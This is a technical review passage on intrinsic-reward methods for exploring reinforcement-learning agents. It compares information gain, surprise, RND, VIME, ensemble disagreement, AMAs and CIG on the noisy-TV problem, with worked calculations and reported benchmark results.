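Suppose an agent tosses a coin whose probability of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The uncertainty about the first toss is 0.693 nats. Most of it, 0.5 nats, is noise, as it was for the win-or-lose option in the first section, whose payout probability was just as unknown. The remaining 0.193 nats are information about p.

Suppose the coin is fair, and heads and tails have come up equally often. After n tosses, the variance of the agent's belief about p is roughly 1/(4n). For small variances, the information gain is about the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), which comes to 1/(2n).

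| Tosses so far | Expected surprise of the next toss | Information gain of the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

Averaged over all possible biases, a million tosses have a total surprise of about 500,006 nats, of which only about 6.5 are information about the bias. An agent rewarded for surprise and given several coins will end up tossing the fairest one. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an average surprise of only 0.33 nats once the agent knows its bias.

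The information gained from observing outcomes with fixed probabilities always approaches zero, but this can take a long time if there are many possible outcomes. For a source with k possible outcomes, the gain from the next observation is about (k − 1)/(2n) nats after n observations, once n is much larger than k. Suppose a noisy TV shows one of a million images at random, and an agent starts with a uniform prior over all possible sets of image frequencies. The first image provides 0.42 nats of information, and after a million images the next one still provides about 0.22. The agent is learning how often each image appears, so its reward is accurate even though the knowledge is useless. If its prior gave substantial weight to the possibility that all images are equally likely, its reward would fall much sooner.

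### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world entirely. The idea comes from the theory of universal agents, which are ideal agents with unlimited computing power that consider a vast range of computable environments. The best known of them, AIXI, maximises reward, but according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), it explores too little to overcome the bias of its initial beliefs. A knowledge-seeking agent collects no reward from the environment, so it never has to trade off exploration against reward.

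Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe three versions. Each gives every environment ν a weight w(ν) and forecasts the next observation e with probability

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e),

where ν(e) is the probability of e in environment ν. The versions differ only in their rewards:

- The Shannon agent receives −log ξ(e), the surprise.
- The Square agent receives −ξ(e), which is also higher for less probable observations.
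- The Kullback-Leibler agent receives the fall in the entropy of its weights, which is the information gain.

The Kullback-Leibler agent's reward can be negative on a single step, because an observation can leave the agent less certain. For example, if an observation moves its weights on two environments from 90 and 10 percent to 50 percent each, their entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Other definitions of information gain use the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative and here equals 0.51 nats. Both definitions have the same expected value at every step, so they lead to the same plans.

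Deterministic environments have no noise, and ν(e) is always 0 or 1, so the forecast is uncertain only if the agent does not know which environment it is in. The Shannon and Kullback-Leibler agents therefore expect the same reward as each other from any given action. Orseau proved that his 2011 agent explores optimally in the long run for a class of planning horizons, but the agent works only in deterministic environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he acknowledged that the agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that an entropy-seeking agent can fail to seek knowledge even without noise, if the environments it considers may end.

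Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the Kullback-Leibler agent to correct this. Its expected reward is the average divergence between each possible environment's predictions and the agent's own. They show that the agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. All the environments make the same predictions about a source of known noise, so the divergence there is zero. The agent avoids traps because entering one would end its chance to learn about anything outside.

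*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared the three agents in a simulated grid of tiles. On each step, an agent observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so there are 16 possible observations. One tile near a corner produces random observations and no reward. If all 16 observations were equally likely there, each step on the tile would have an expected surprise of 2.77 nats, whereas a step through a familiar part of the grid has none. The Shannon and Square agents stayed on the noisy tile and did not explore, while the Kullback-Leibler agent explored the grid normally. This outcome agrees with the theory, although the agents could plan only approximately.

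In another of Aslanides's tests, agents had to find a dispenser in a grid, and the dispenser gave a reward 75 percent of the time. The Shannon and Square agents, which seek entropy, earned more reward on average than an agent designed to maximise it, and Aslanides had no good explanation. The randomness of the rewards may be part of the reason. Their expected surprise is 0.56 nats per step, which would keep an agent that seeks surprise at the dispenser. This would explain why the Shannon and Square agents scored high, but not why the reward-maximising agent scored lower.

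### Information about what?

The Kullback-Leibler agent learns which environment it is in, which is a fixed property of its world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) instead considers an agent that learns about the current state of the world. Before the agent sees how a fair die has landed, it gives each face a probability of one sixth, so the entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Seeing the face reduces the entropy to zero, so each throw provides 1.79 nats of information about the state of the die, however often the agent has thrown it before.

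If the unknown is the set of probabilities of the six faces, the reward shrinks as the agent throws the die. After 100 throws, an agent that began with a uniform prior would gain only about 0.02 nats from the next throw. An agent that already knew the die was fair would gain nothing. The same randomness counts as noise when the agent is trying to learn the probabilities, but as information when it is trying to learn which face came up. Likewise, a noisy TV would keep providing information forever if the agent's model treated the picture as part of the hidden state.

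Every throw of a die creates a new unknown, whereas a die that stays under a cup provides 1.79 nats only once. A coin whose bias drifts, like the options in Piray's experiments, keeps providing information about a parameter. Ignoring hidden states altogether would also be a mistake, because an agent that needs a key from one of six drawers gains the same 1.79 nats by finding it.

Belikov calls the general problem "camping on a toy" and doubts that a better reward can solve it. He suggests changing the environment so that every action uses energy and an agent short of energy loses control of its movements. This should work for agents that maximise empowerment, a reward for how much their actions can influence future observations, since they would have to leave the toy to find food. The solution is less convincing for the die, because an agent with little energy can still watch someone else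 throw it. Belikov proposes experiments on energy limits but reports no results.

A fixed unknown can also be irrelevant to the agent's purpose, as in the earlier example of the shop that hides a customer's favourite product to discover her second choice. In one of Aslanides's runs, a Kullback-Leibler agent first reached the dispenser after 72 steps. At step 200, long after visiting every reachable tile, it was still trying to learn more. Its model treated every tile separately, so the agent learned nothing about the other tiles from finding a dispenser on one. Nor could it rule out a dispenser after a visit without a reward, because dispensers give rewards only some of the time.

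For an agent built solely to learn, this is correct behaviour. An agent with a task needs some limit on its curiosity, such as counting only information about the best action, as the original IDS does. BayesExp, a universal agent designed by Tor Lattimore, limits its curiosity differently. It normally maximises reward, but whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time, it spends a fixed period seeking information and then reconsiders. Leike and Hutter report that in every computable random environment, the value of its behaviour, averaged over time, converges to the best achievable, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. BayesExp can still spend these periods learning useless facts, but the average reward lost this way tends to zero.

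### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares many intrinsic rewards exactly in a single constructed environment. A machine has a display and an alarm, which rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses permanently between inspection and play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play, the display shows digits in random colours, and the agent can change the digits by pressing buttons. The agent knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. In both modes, readings of the display alternate with readings of the alarm.

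The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm reading, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. Only inspection reveals at the start whether the alarm will ring. An agent that chooses play can wait for the alarm, but it can never be certain from silence alone that the alarm will never ring.

Viteri and colleagues define one policy as exploring at least as well as another if a fixed procedure can turn its record into an accurate imitation of the other's record, whichever world is the real one. An inspecting agent can imitate a playing agent because it sees the same alarm readings and can generate the random colours itself. A playing agent can't imitate an inspecting agent. If it has heard no alarm so far, its record is the same whether the alarm rings later or never, so any guess at what inspection would have shown will be wrong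 at least half the time in one of those worlds. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error in the worst world is (1 − s)/2.

The table applies their formulas to the two choices, with γ again the discount factor.

| Reward | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, γ = 0.9 | 2.7 bits | 8.0 bits |
| Count-based bonus, 10,000 steps | about 200 | about 338 |
| Information gain, γ = 0.9 | 1.68 bits | 1.27 bits |
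| Information gain, γ = 0.99 | 1.96 bits | 1.91 bits |
| Information gain, undiscounted | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The agent expects 2 bits of surprise from the startup observation in either mode, because a meaningless random label is as unpredictable as the answer it would get from inspection. Each later reading of an active display adds 1 bit. Play also makes the alarm more surprising, because an agent that has skipped inspection is worse at predicting it. Its expected surprise at the first alarm reading is 0.81 bits, versus an average of 0.5 after inspection. Viteri and colleagues prove that the Shannon and Square rewards both lead to play for every discount factor below 1, so a more patient agent makes the same mistake.

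The count-based bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen an observation before. After inspection, the agent sees almost only zeros, and the bonus for seeing another zero keeps shrinking. An active display shows a wider range of labels, each one less familiar to the agent. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, the agent that maximises this bonus skips inspection. Maximising empowerment also leads to play, because the agent can change the digits only while the display is on.

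An agent rewarded for information gain about the alarm inspects for every discount factor below 1, because inspection provides a full bit at the start and the display contributes nothing. This advantage shrinks as γ approaches 1 and disappears at γ = 1, where both policies gain 2 bits on average, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that maximises the undiscounted total therefore has no reason to inspect. After ten silent alarm readings, a playing agent thinks there is only a 0.1 percent chance that the alarm has yet to ring, and this chance continues to fall.

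In the worst world, the loss from skipping inspection never goes away. On average over the agent's beliefs, however, an agent that plays has learned 1.87 of the 2 bits after five alarm readings and eventually learns almost everything. The alarm environment therefore shows that surprise can lead to the wrong choice, but the average loss there is small because the agent watches the alarm in either mode. Aslanides's noisy tile shows the damage more clearly, because an agent that stays on it learns nothing about the rest of the grid.

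Another example from Viteri and colleagues has a lasting cost even on average. It tests the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the entropy of its own choices plus the entropy of the next state. The agent has one decision to make. It can read an unknown bit, with a predictable result for any given value of the bit, or move at random to one of two states that reveal nothing. If it reads with probability p, its total reward is

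−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln 2.

This reward is highest at p = 1/3, so the best policy misses the bit two thirds of the time and cannot try again. A policy that always reads the bit gets a reward of zero.

### Rewards for changing beliefs

Information gain is one of several ways to reward an agent for changing its mind. Let q be its beliefs before an observation and p its beliefs after it, with one probability for each possible world. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other rewards:

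- Brier: Σ (p − q)²
- Hellinger: Σ (√p − √q)²
- Absolute: Σ |p − q|.

Orseau and colleagues proposed the Hellinger and absolute rewards for knowledge-seeking agents. All of these rewards are zero if an observation leaves beliefs unchanged, so they don't attract agents to known noise. In the alarm environment, the Hellinger and absolute rewards do slightly better than information gain because they lead the agent to inspect with or without discounting.

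They fail in a deterministic example with 16 equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four bits. The agent can either see all four bits at once or see the first three one at a time and never see the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals.

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
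| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

With the absolute reward, ruling out half of the remaining worlds always earns 1, so learning three bits one at a time earns 3. Learning all four bits at once raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, for a total change of 30/16, or about 1.88. No single observation can earn more than 2, however much it reveals, and the Hellinger reward has the same limit. For every discount factor from 0.9 up, an agent that maximises either reward will learn less in order to change its beliefs more often.

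Information gain avoids this because each reward is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The intermediate entropies cancel when the rewards are added up, so the undiscounted total depends only on the agent's initial and final uncertainty. The Brier reward has the same property in expectation, with the sum of squared probabilities in place of entropy. To be safe, a reward must therefore be unaffected by noise and also give the same total for the same knowledge, however many steps the agent takes to acquire it.

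### When more information always earns more

Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that gives a nonzero initial probability to each of a finite number of possible worlds. They prove that a policy that explores strictly better than another always has a higher undiscounted total of both information gain and the Brier reward. If some policy can imitate every other policy's record, the policies with the highest total for either reward are exactly those that can do so. The theorem covers any reward of this kind based on a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. It applies to both noisy and deterministic worlds and does not assume that the agent can ever identify its world with certainty.

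The proof uses the average error to bound the worst error. If every world has an initial probability of at least a, a procedure whose average error is ε has an error of at most ε/a in every world. With a = 0.01 and an average error of 0.0001, the worst error is at most 0.01. The alarm environment has infinitely many worlds and no smallest probability, so the average error can approach zero while the worst error stays at one half. If the alarm had to ring within its first 20 readings or not at all, the theorem would apply. The undiscounted totals would still tie, but that would be correct, because a playing agent would know the answer after 20 readings.

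The theorem does not extend to discounted totals in general, even though discounting leads to inspection in the alarm environment. Suppose one action reveals only one bit, immediately, while another reveals that bit and two more, all after 20 steps. The slower action explores better by the standard of Viteri and colleagues, which sets no time limit. With γ = 0.9, however, its three bits are worth only 0.36, compared with 1 for the immediate bit, so an agent that maximises discounted information gain takes the faster action.

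For infinite sets of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always rises when a policy explores strictly better. The score is the sum of the errors the agent would make in imitating a long list of other experiments. No general algorithm can compute it, so they tested simpler versions on 22 small sets of worlds, with three-step plans. The version based on average error beat the Brier reward on 18 sets, tied on two and lost on two. This is weak evidence, because they designed the presentation and controls after looking at these sets, and in an earlier benchmark their approach never beat the Brier reward.

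All of these theorems describe policies that maximise a reward exactly, and they do not cover how an agent would find such a policy by trial and error. If the agent could restart the same machine many times during training, it would probably try inspection at least once. It would then know whether the alarm will ring, even if it finally settles on always playing.

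## How noise enters estimates of information gain

If an agent's beliefs are exact, information gain gives it no reward for noise it already understands. Neural networks can only approximate exact beliefs, so agents that learn from images use rewards that take less computation. Noise affects each of these rewards differently.

### Prediction error

The simplest substitute is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation and receives the squared error of each prediction as a reward. Suppose the observation is a single number with noise of standard deviation ρ, and the model's prediction differs from the true average by e. The expected reward is

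e² + ρ².

Training reduces e² but not ρ². For example, suppose a new corridor has no noise and the model's prediction there is off by 1, while a noisy TV has ρ = 10 and the model already knows its average. The agent receives a reward of 1 for walking down the corridor and about 100 for watching the TV, and only the corridor's reward will fall with training. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) adds that prediction error can also persist in a world without true randomness if the model is too simple, learns poorly or sees only part of the state.

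The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts selected features of the next observation instead of its pixels. Its reward is

‖ φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a) ‖²,

where φ(s′) stands for the features of the next observation and φ̂(s, a) for the prediction. To obtain the features, ICM trains a network to infer from two consecutive observations which action the agent took between them. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this, so the features tend to leave them out. But if a screen changes only when the agent presses a button, the change shows that the agent pressed it, and the features have a reason to include the screen.

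Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in ordinary games, so they built a test for it, a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Learning slowed drastically when the researchers added a TV and an action that changed its channel, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

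### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict what will happen next. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a network f has fixed random weights, and a second network f̂ learns to copy its output on the observations the agent has collected. The reward is the copying error on the new observation,

‖ f̂(s′) − f(s′) ‖².

The output f(s′) is always the same for a given observation, so the second network has no noise to learn. Its error is small for familiar observations and usually larger for unfamiliar ones, which makes the reward a substitute for a visit count.

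RND rewards noise when the noise produces new observations. A TV with ten fixed pictures soon stops giving a reward, but a screen of random pixels shows a new image every time. The reward depends only on s′, so the agent can't use it to learn that one action keeps producing new images of no value. How much reward the random screen continues to give depends on how well f̂ generalises from the images it has been trained on. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful training method could make f̂ match f on every input, which would remove the reward for unexplored rooms as well as for the TV.

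### The variational network of VIME

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), a 2016 method by Rein Houthooft and colleagues, tries to measure information gain itself. Its model is a variational network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. After every transition the agent updates these distributions and receives the divergence of the new ones from the old:

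D( q_new ‖ q_old ).

If the updates were exact and the agent knew the size of the noise, this reward would on average equal the information gain. An agent that underestimates the noise changes its beliefs too much after each outcome. For example, if it is learning a single average and assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 100, its expected reward after n observations is about 100/(2n) nats instead of 1/(2n). After 1,000 observations, it still receives 0.05 nats per observation, as much as it should have received after ten.

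Even so, this reward eventually fades when updates are exact. It may not fade for a variational network, which learns by gradient steps. An outcome far from the prediction produces a large gradient even when the agent has nothing to learn from it. If the step size never shrinks, noisy outcomes will keep moving the weights, and the agent will keep receiving a reward for them.

### Ensemble disagreement

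The agent can calculate VIME's reward only after seeing an action's outcome, but it can calculate ensemble disagreement beforehand and so use it for planning. The agent trains several models to predict the next observation and takes the variance of their predictions, as C51-IDS does with its ten value estimates. In theory, this variance eventually falls to zero however noisy the outcomes are, because every model learns to predict the average outcome.

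When data are limited, models fitted to different noisy samples disagree. If each model averages n samples, the disagreement is about ρ²/n. After 100 samples, it is 0.0025 for a quiet transition with ρ = 0.5 and 0.04 for a noisy one with ρ = 2, but the information gain is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 nats, for both. The agent has to sample the noisy transition 16 times as often to make the two disagreements equal. The extra samples are necessary if the agent needs both averages to the same absolute precision, but wasted if it has no use for the noisy one.

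Training every model on the same samples removes this difference, but the models can then all learn the same wrong average, as the heads of C51-IDS can.

Disagreement can also stop falling too early. Suppose each model moves its prediction 1 percent of the way towards every outcome it trains on, and the models train on separate random draws from the agent's experience. Each prediction keeps fluctuating around the true average with a variance of about 0.005ρ², so disagreement stops falling at the level it should reach after about 200 samples. The agent will then prefer the noisy transition to any with less disagreement, including less noisy ones from which it could still learn. Reducing the step size during training would reduce the remaining disagreement, but would also make the models slower to adapt to newly discovered places.

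Small ensembles add further error. With five models and normally distributed predictions, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of the true variance. An agent that searches for the highest disagreement will tend to find transitions where the estimate is too high.

### Dividing by the noise, and when the bonus fades

Caron and colleagues use an ensemble of models that each predict a probability distribution over outcomes. Their reward is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It equals the expected information gain if the agent considers each model in the ensemble equally likely and rules out all others.

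Suppose two models predict averages that are 1 apart. The variance of their predictions is 0.25, regardless of the noise. If both models predict a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one outcome almost certainly shows which is right, and the divergence is close to its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 0.001 nats. The reward therefore accounts for noise, but its accuracy depends on the models' noise estimates. If they estimate the standard deviation as 1 when it is 10, the divergence is 0.11 nats, about ninety times too high.

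Caron and colleagues prove that exact information gain goes to zero as data accumulate. They assume that each outcome is an unknown function of state and action plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. They also assume that the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and that the data can eventually distinguish the true model from the alternatives. Under these assumptions, the agent's action values converge to those it would have without the bonus.

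The fading can be very slow. For a smooth function and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

n^( −1 / (2 + d/α) ),

where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures the smoothness of the function. If α is 2 and constants are ignored, the rate reaches 0.1 after 1,000 samples in two dimensions and after a trillion in twenty. The rate applies to randomly collected data, and an agent that chooses its samples well may do better. The proofs cover exact beliefs, so they don't guarantee that the disagreement of a neural network ensemble will fade.

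To test this, Caron and colleagues added noise to Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version the noise was constant, and in the other it was larger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As a random policy collected data, the ensemble's information gain fell towards zero in both versions, but prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero.

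They then compared agents that used the ensemble to plan ahead, giving each agent 1,000 steps. With constant noise, an agent rewarded for information gain solved the task in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 10 for one rewarded for entropy. With variable noise, the figures were 18 and 8. Constant noise adds the same amount to the entropy of every transition, so the two rewards should have ranked transitions the same way if they were calculated exactly. Since most of the difference appeared even with constant noise, errors in the estimates probably mattered more than attraction to noisy states.

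In a chain of 50 states, Gaussian processes explored only slightly better than ensembles. This supports using ensembles, but the chain had no noise, so the comparison does not test how well ensembles ignore noise.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Another approach keeps prediction error and subtracts an estimate of the noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, call agents of this kind aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs). An AMA's network has two outputs, a predicted average m̂ and a predicted noise variance v̂. For a single number, the reward is

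(s′ − m̂)² − w v̂,

and for an image the agent adds up these terms over all pixels. The weight w determines how much of the predicted variance it subtracts. The network learns both outputs by minimising

(s′ − m̂)² / v̂ + b ln v̂.

A large v̂ reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term. The constant b sets how strongly the loss penalizes a large predicted variance. For a given average squared error, the loss is lowest when v̂ equals that error divided by b. With b = 1, v̂ therefore estimates the average squared error.

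The average squared error is e² + ρ², and the network cannot separate the noise from the model's own error. If v̂ converged to this average for a transition while the model's prediction was still wrong, it would include e² as well. With w = b = 1, the expected reward would then be zero even if the agent still had a lot to learn, although Mavor-Parker and colleagues present the subtraction as leaving only epistemic uncertainty. The reward therefore comes from transitions where v̂ is still too low, either because they are new or because the network learns their variance slowly.

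The method can fail when v̂ adapts slowly. Suppose v̂ starts at zero and moves 1 percent of the way towards the squared error at every visit, and the TV has a noise variance of 100. After 100 visits, v̂ is 63, and the agent still receives an average reward of 37 for watching noise. The reward takes about 460 visits to drop below 1, which is the prediction error in the new corridor.

Hou, An and Du (2025) measured this delay in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* using images of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one was followed by a random digit from two to nine. An AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero for both transitions, and until then it would have favoured the random one. Rewards from Hou and colleagues' own method, which is based on learning progress, took about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates can also be unreliable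 for observations unlike the training data. The reward may therefore become less reliable as an agent moves further into unfamiliar states.

### What happened to ensembles and RND

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested AMAs in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms and doors. In their noisy version, one otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. An AMA and an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored about equally well without this noise, but adding it made the prediction-error agent visit far fewer states and left the AMA almost unaffected. RND explored well without the noise but poorly with it, while ensemble disagreement did well in both versions.

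The AMA's success in MiniGrid depended on a setting that exaggerates the noise. The table gives the number of new states visited with w = 1. These counts come from an early version of the code that counted only one of 16 parallel copies of the agent. The second column follows from the loss function above.

| b | Value of v̂ that minimises the loss | States without TV | States with TV |
|---|---|---|---|
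| 0.1 | 10 times the average squared error | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | the average squared error | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | a tenth of the average squared error | 44 | 3 |

With the statistically correct setting, b = 1, the TV trapped the agent. One likely reason is that the MiniGrid agent replaced negative rewards with zero. Even if v̂ is exactly right, a noisy outcome is sometimes further from the prediction than expected, which gives a positive reward, and sometimes closer, which gives a negative one. These rewards cancel on average, but setting the negative ones to zero leaves a positive average reward for noise. With b = 0.1, v̂ is so large that the reward is rarely positive. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give a different reason for the low setting, which may also be true, that MiniGrid's sparse observations make the network less likely to predict uncertainty.

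The next tests used Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, with an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The agents received only intrinsic reward. When the noise was available, the AMA did much better than the others, and RND, ICM and ensemble disagreement all did badly. In Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fails if the noise source contains a large number of new states. This fits how ensembles learn, since the models may disagree on each unfamiliar image.

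Without noise, however, RND and ICM did better than the AMA in both games. In Mario with w = 2, raising b from 1 to 10 increased the distance the AMA covered from 616 to 1,092 without noise, but reduced it from 715 to 451 with noise. In the main setting, w = 2 and b = 1, the expected reward for well-understood noise is negative, so the agent is averse to noise instead of indifferent to it.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a noisy TV that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. An ICM agent learned to leave and re-enter repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Subtracting the predicted variance of the features stopped this behaviour. Most of the other methods did not behave this way, but they did not explore the maze particularly well.

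### Information from a whole plan

The methods so far score each transition separately, so an agent that plans 15 steps ahead could collect the same reward 15 times by imagining repeated visits to one uncertain place, even though the later visits would teach it less. Conditional Information Gain (*CIG*) subtracts what the earlier steps of a plan would already have revealed.

The method treats the members of an ensemble as the possible worlds and asks how much a whole plan would reveal about which member is right. Let Kₜₜ be the total disagreement at step t, and Kⱼₜ a measure of how closely the pattern of disagreement at step t matches the pattern at step j. If two models differ in the same way at both steps, the second observation is largely redundant. The reward at step t is

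log( Kₜₜ + N − Rₜ ),

where N is the estimated noise variance, summed over the dimensions of the prediction, and Rₜ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps explain. Suppose N = 1 and the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps. The first step earns log 5, or 1.61. If the second repeats the same disagreement, R is 4²/5 = 3.2 and the reward is only 0.59. If it involves an unrelated disagreement, the agent earns 1.61 again.

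The noise term N reduces the value of small disagreements. Without redundancy, the reward exceeds its minimum of log N by

log( 1 + Kₜₜ/N ),

which has the same form as the information measure in IDS. But *CIG* uses a single value of N for every state and action. The term can't lower the reward for a noisy transition relative to a quiet one with the same disagreement, and if noise has inflated the disagreement, the noisy transition ranks higher. The derivation relies on this assumption of equal noise, because only then does maximising information gain amount to maximising the entropy of the ensemble's combined forecast.

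*CIG* compares its method with six others in three MiniGrid tasks, using five seeds per task. Plan2Explore, the closest comparison, uses the same ensemble but rewards the disagreement at each step separately. APT rewards an agent for visiting states that are far apart.

| Task | Without noise | With noisy TV |
|---|---|---|
| Seven connected rooms | CIG succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore | CIG ahead of Plan2Explore, others near zero |
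| Corridor with locked doors | CIG about level with APT, Plan2Explore behind | CIG ahead of Plan2Explore, others near zero |
| Maze with obstacles | APT succeeded about twice as often as CIG | CIG ahead of Plan2Explore, others near zero |

The methods near zero included RND, ICM and a method that multiplied ensemble disagreement by a novelty bonus. An ensemble therefore doesn't protect an agent from noise if another part of the agent's reward responds to it.

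Ensemble methods are immune to a noisy TV only once their models agree on the average outcome, although *CIG* describes them as immune by construction. That description fits the results of Mavor-Parker and colleagues in MiniGrid, where their ensemble also resisted the noise, but not their results in Mario and Space Invaders. In one of *CIG*'s own tests, with a four-legged robot exploring a maze, a noisy TV reduced Plan2Explore's coverage, while CIG kept nearly all of its own.

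CIG's advantage over Plan2Explore probably comes mostly from avoiding redundant steps. In the robot maze without a TV, removing the redundancy term slowed exploration, but removing the noise term N as well made no clear further difference. *CIG* does not report the same test with a TV, so how much N contributes there is unknown.

### Can current methods separate noise from ignorance?

Several benchmarks have tested whether a network's two uncertainty estimates measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods on image classification. Twelve of them can split uncertainty into average entropy and mutual information, as described at the start of this report. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method they could test.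 On a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve, including deep ensembles.

Even accurate estimates could be correlated, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and a model should therefore know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired a detector of unusual images with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. Much of the overlap must therefore come from the methods rather than the images.

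Other tests had similar results. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the two estimates influence each other in ensembles and other models. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the information-theoretic split nor a method that predicts noise in a classifier's raw scores separated the two kinds of uncertainty. In one of its examples, training restricted a model too strongly, so the model's estimates showed noise where they should have shown ignorance.

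*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports more favourable results for deep ensembles, which performed best and mixed the two uncertainties least across 19 combinations of methods and three datasets. It suggests that a possible cause of mixing is epistemic collapse, where the models agree although they lack data. All these tests used fixed sets of images or other supervised data, whereas an exploring agent collects more data wherever its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is high. The new data can correct an estimate that was too high if the models then disagree less. But an agent that mistakes ignorance for noise may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

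### Is a correct ranking enough?

An agent that only has to choose the most informative action may not need accurate uncertainty estimates. *CLEAR* (2025) argues this for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. Only the order of the examples by epistemic uncertainty matters for that choice, and many methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function also depend more on relative than on absolute uncertainty.

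*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) describes a five-member ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's disagreement ranked its errors well but underestimated their size. Over 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Only 4.6 percent of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68 percent expected of a well-calibrated normal forecast. One cause was that every member received the ensemble's average prediction as input for the next step, so their differences could not build up. When each member continued from its own predictions, the share of errors within one predicted standard deviation rose to 33 percent.

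The ensemble's noise estimates were worse. Its training procedure draws a random prediction with mean m̂ and standard deviation ρ̂ and penalises the squared error, which on average is

(s′ − m̂)² + ρ̂².

The loss is lowest when ρ̂ is zero, however noisy the data are, and Singh found that the learned noise estimate fell towards zero. The robot's policy never uses this estimate, but an agent that divided disagreement by it would calculate very large information gains everywhere. Singh tested one robot, one gait and one dataset, and used the ensemble's disagreement to penalise uncertain actions, so the results do not show how disagreement would perform as an exploration bonus.

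Correlation with actual error is also the wrong test of an exploration reward, because actual error includes noise. A reward that ranked transitions perfectly by total error would lead the agent to the noisy TV. The reward should rank transitions by the part of their error that more data could remove, and raw disagreement does not rank them by information gain if their noise differs.

Even a correct ranking is enough only if the agent makes one choice at a time and has no other reward. Suppose one option has an estimated mean of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has a mean of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3. With a bonus of twice the uncertainty, the options score 5.2 and 5.1, so the agent picks the first. If it overestimates both uncertainties tenfold, their order is unchanged, but the scores become 7 and 10.5, so the agent picks the second. A smaller multiple would correct an error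 that is the same everywhere, but not one that varies between states or changes during training.

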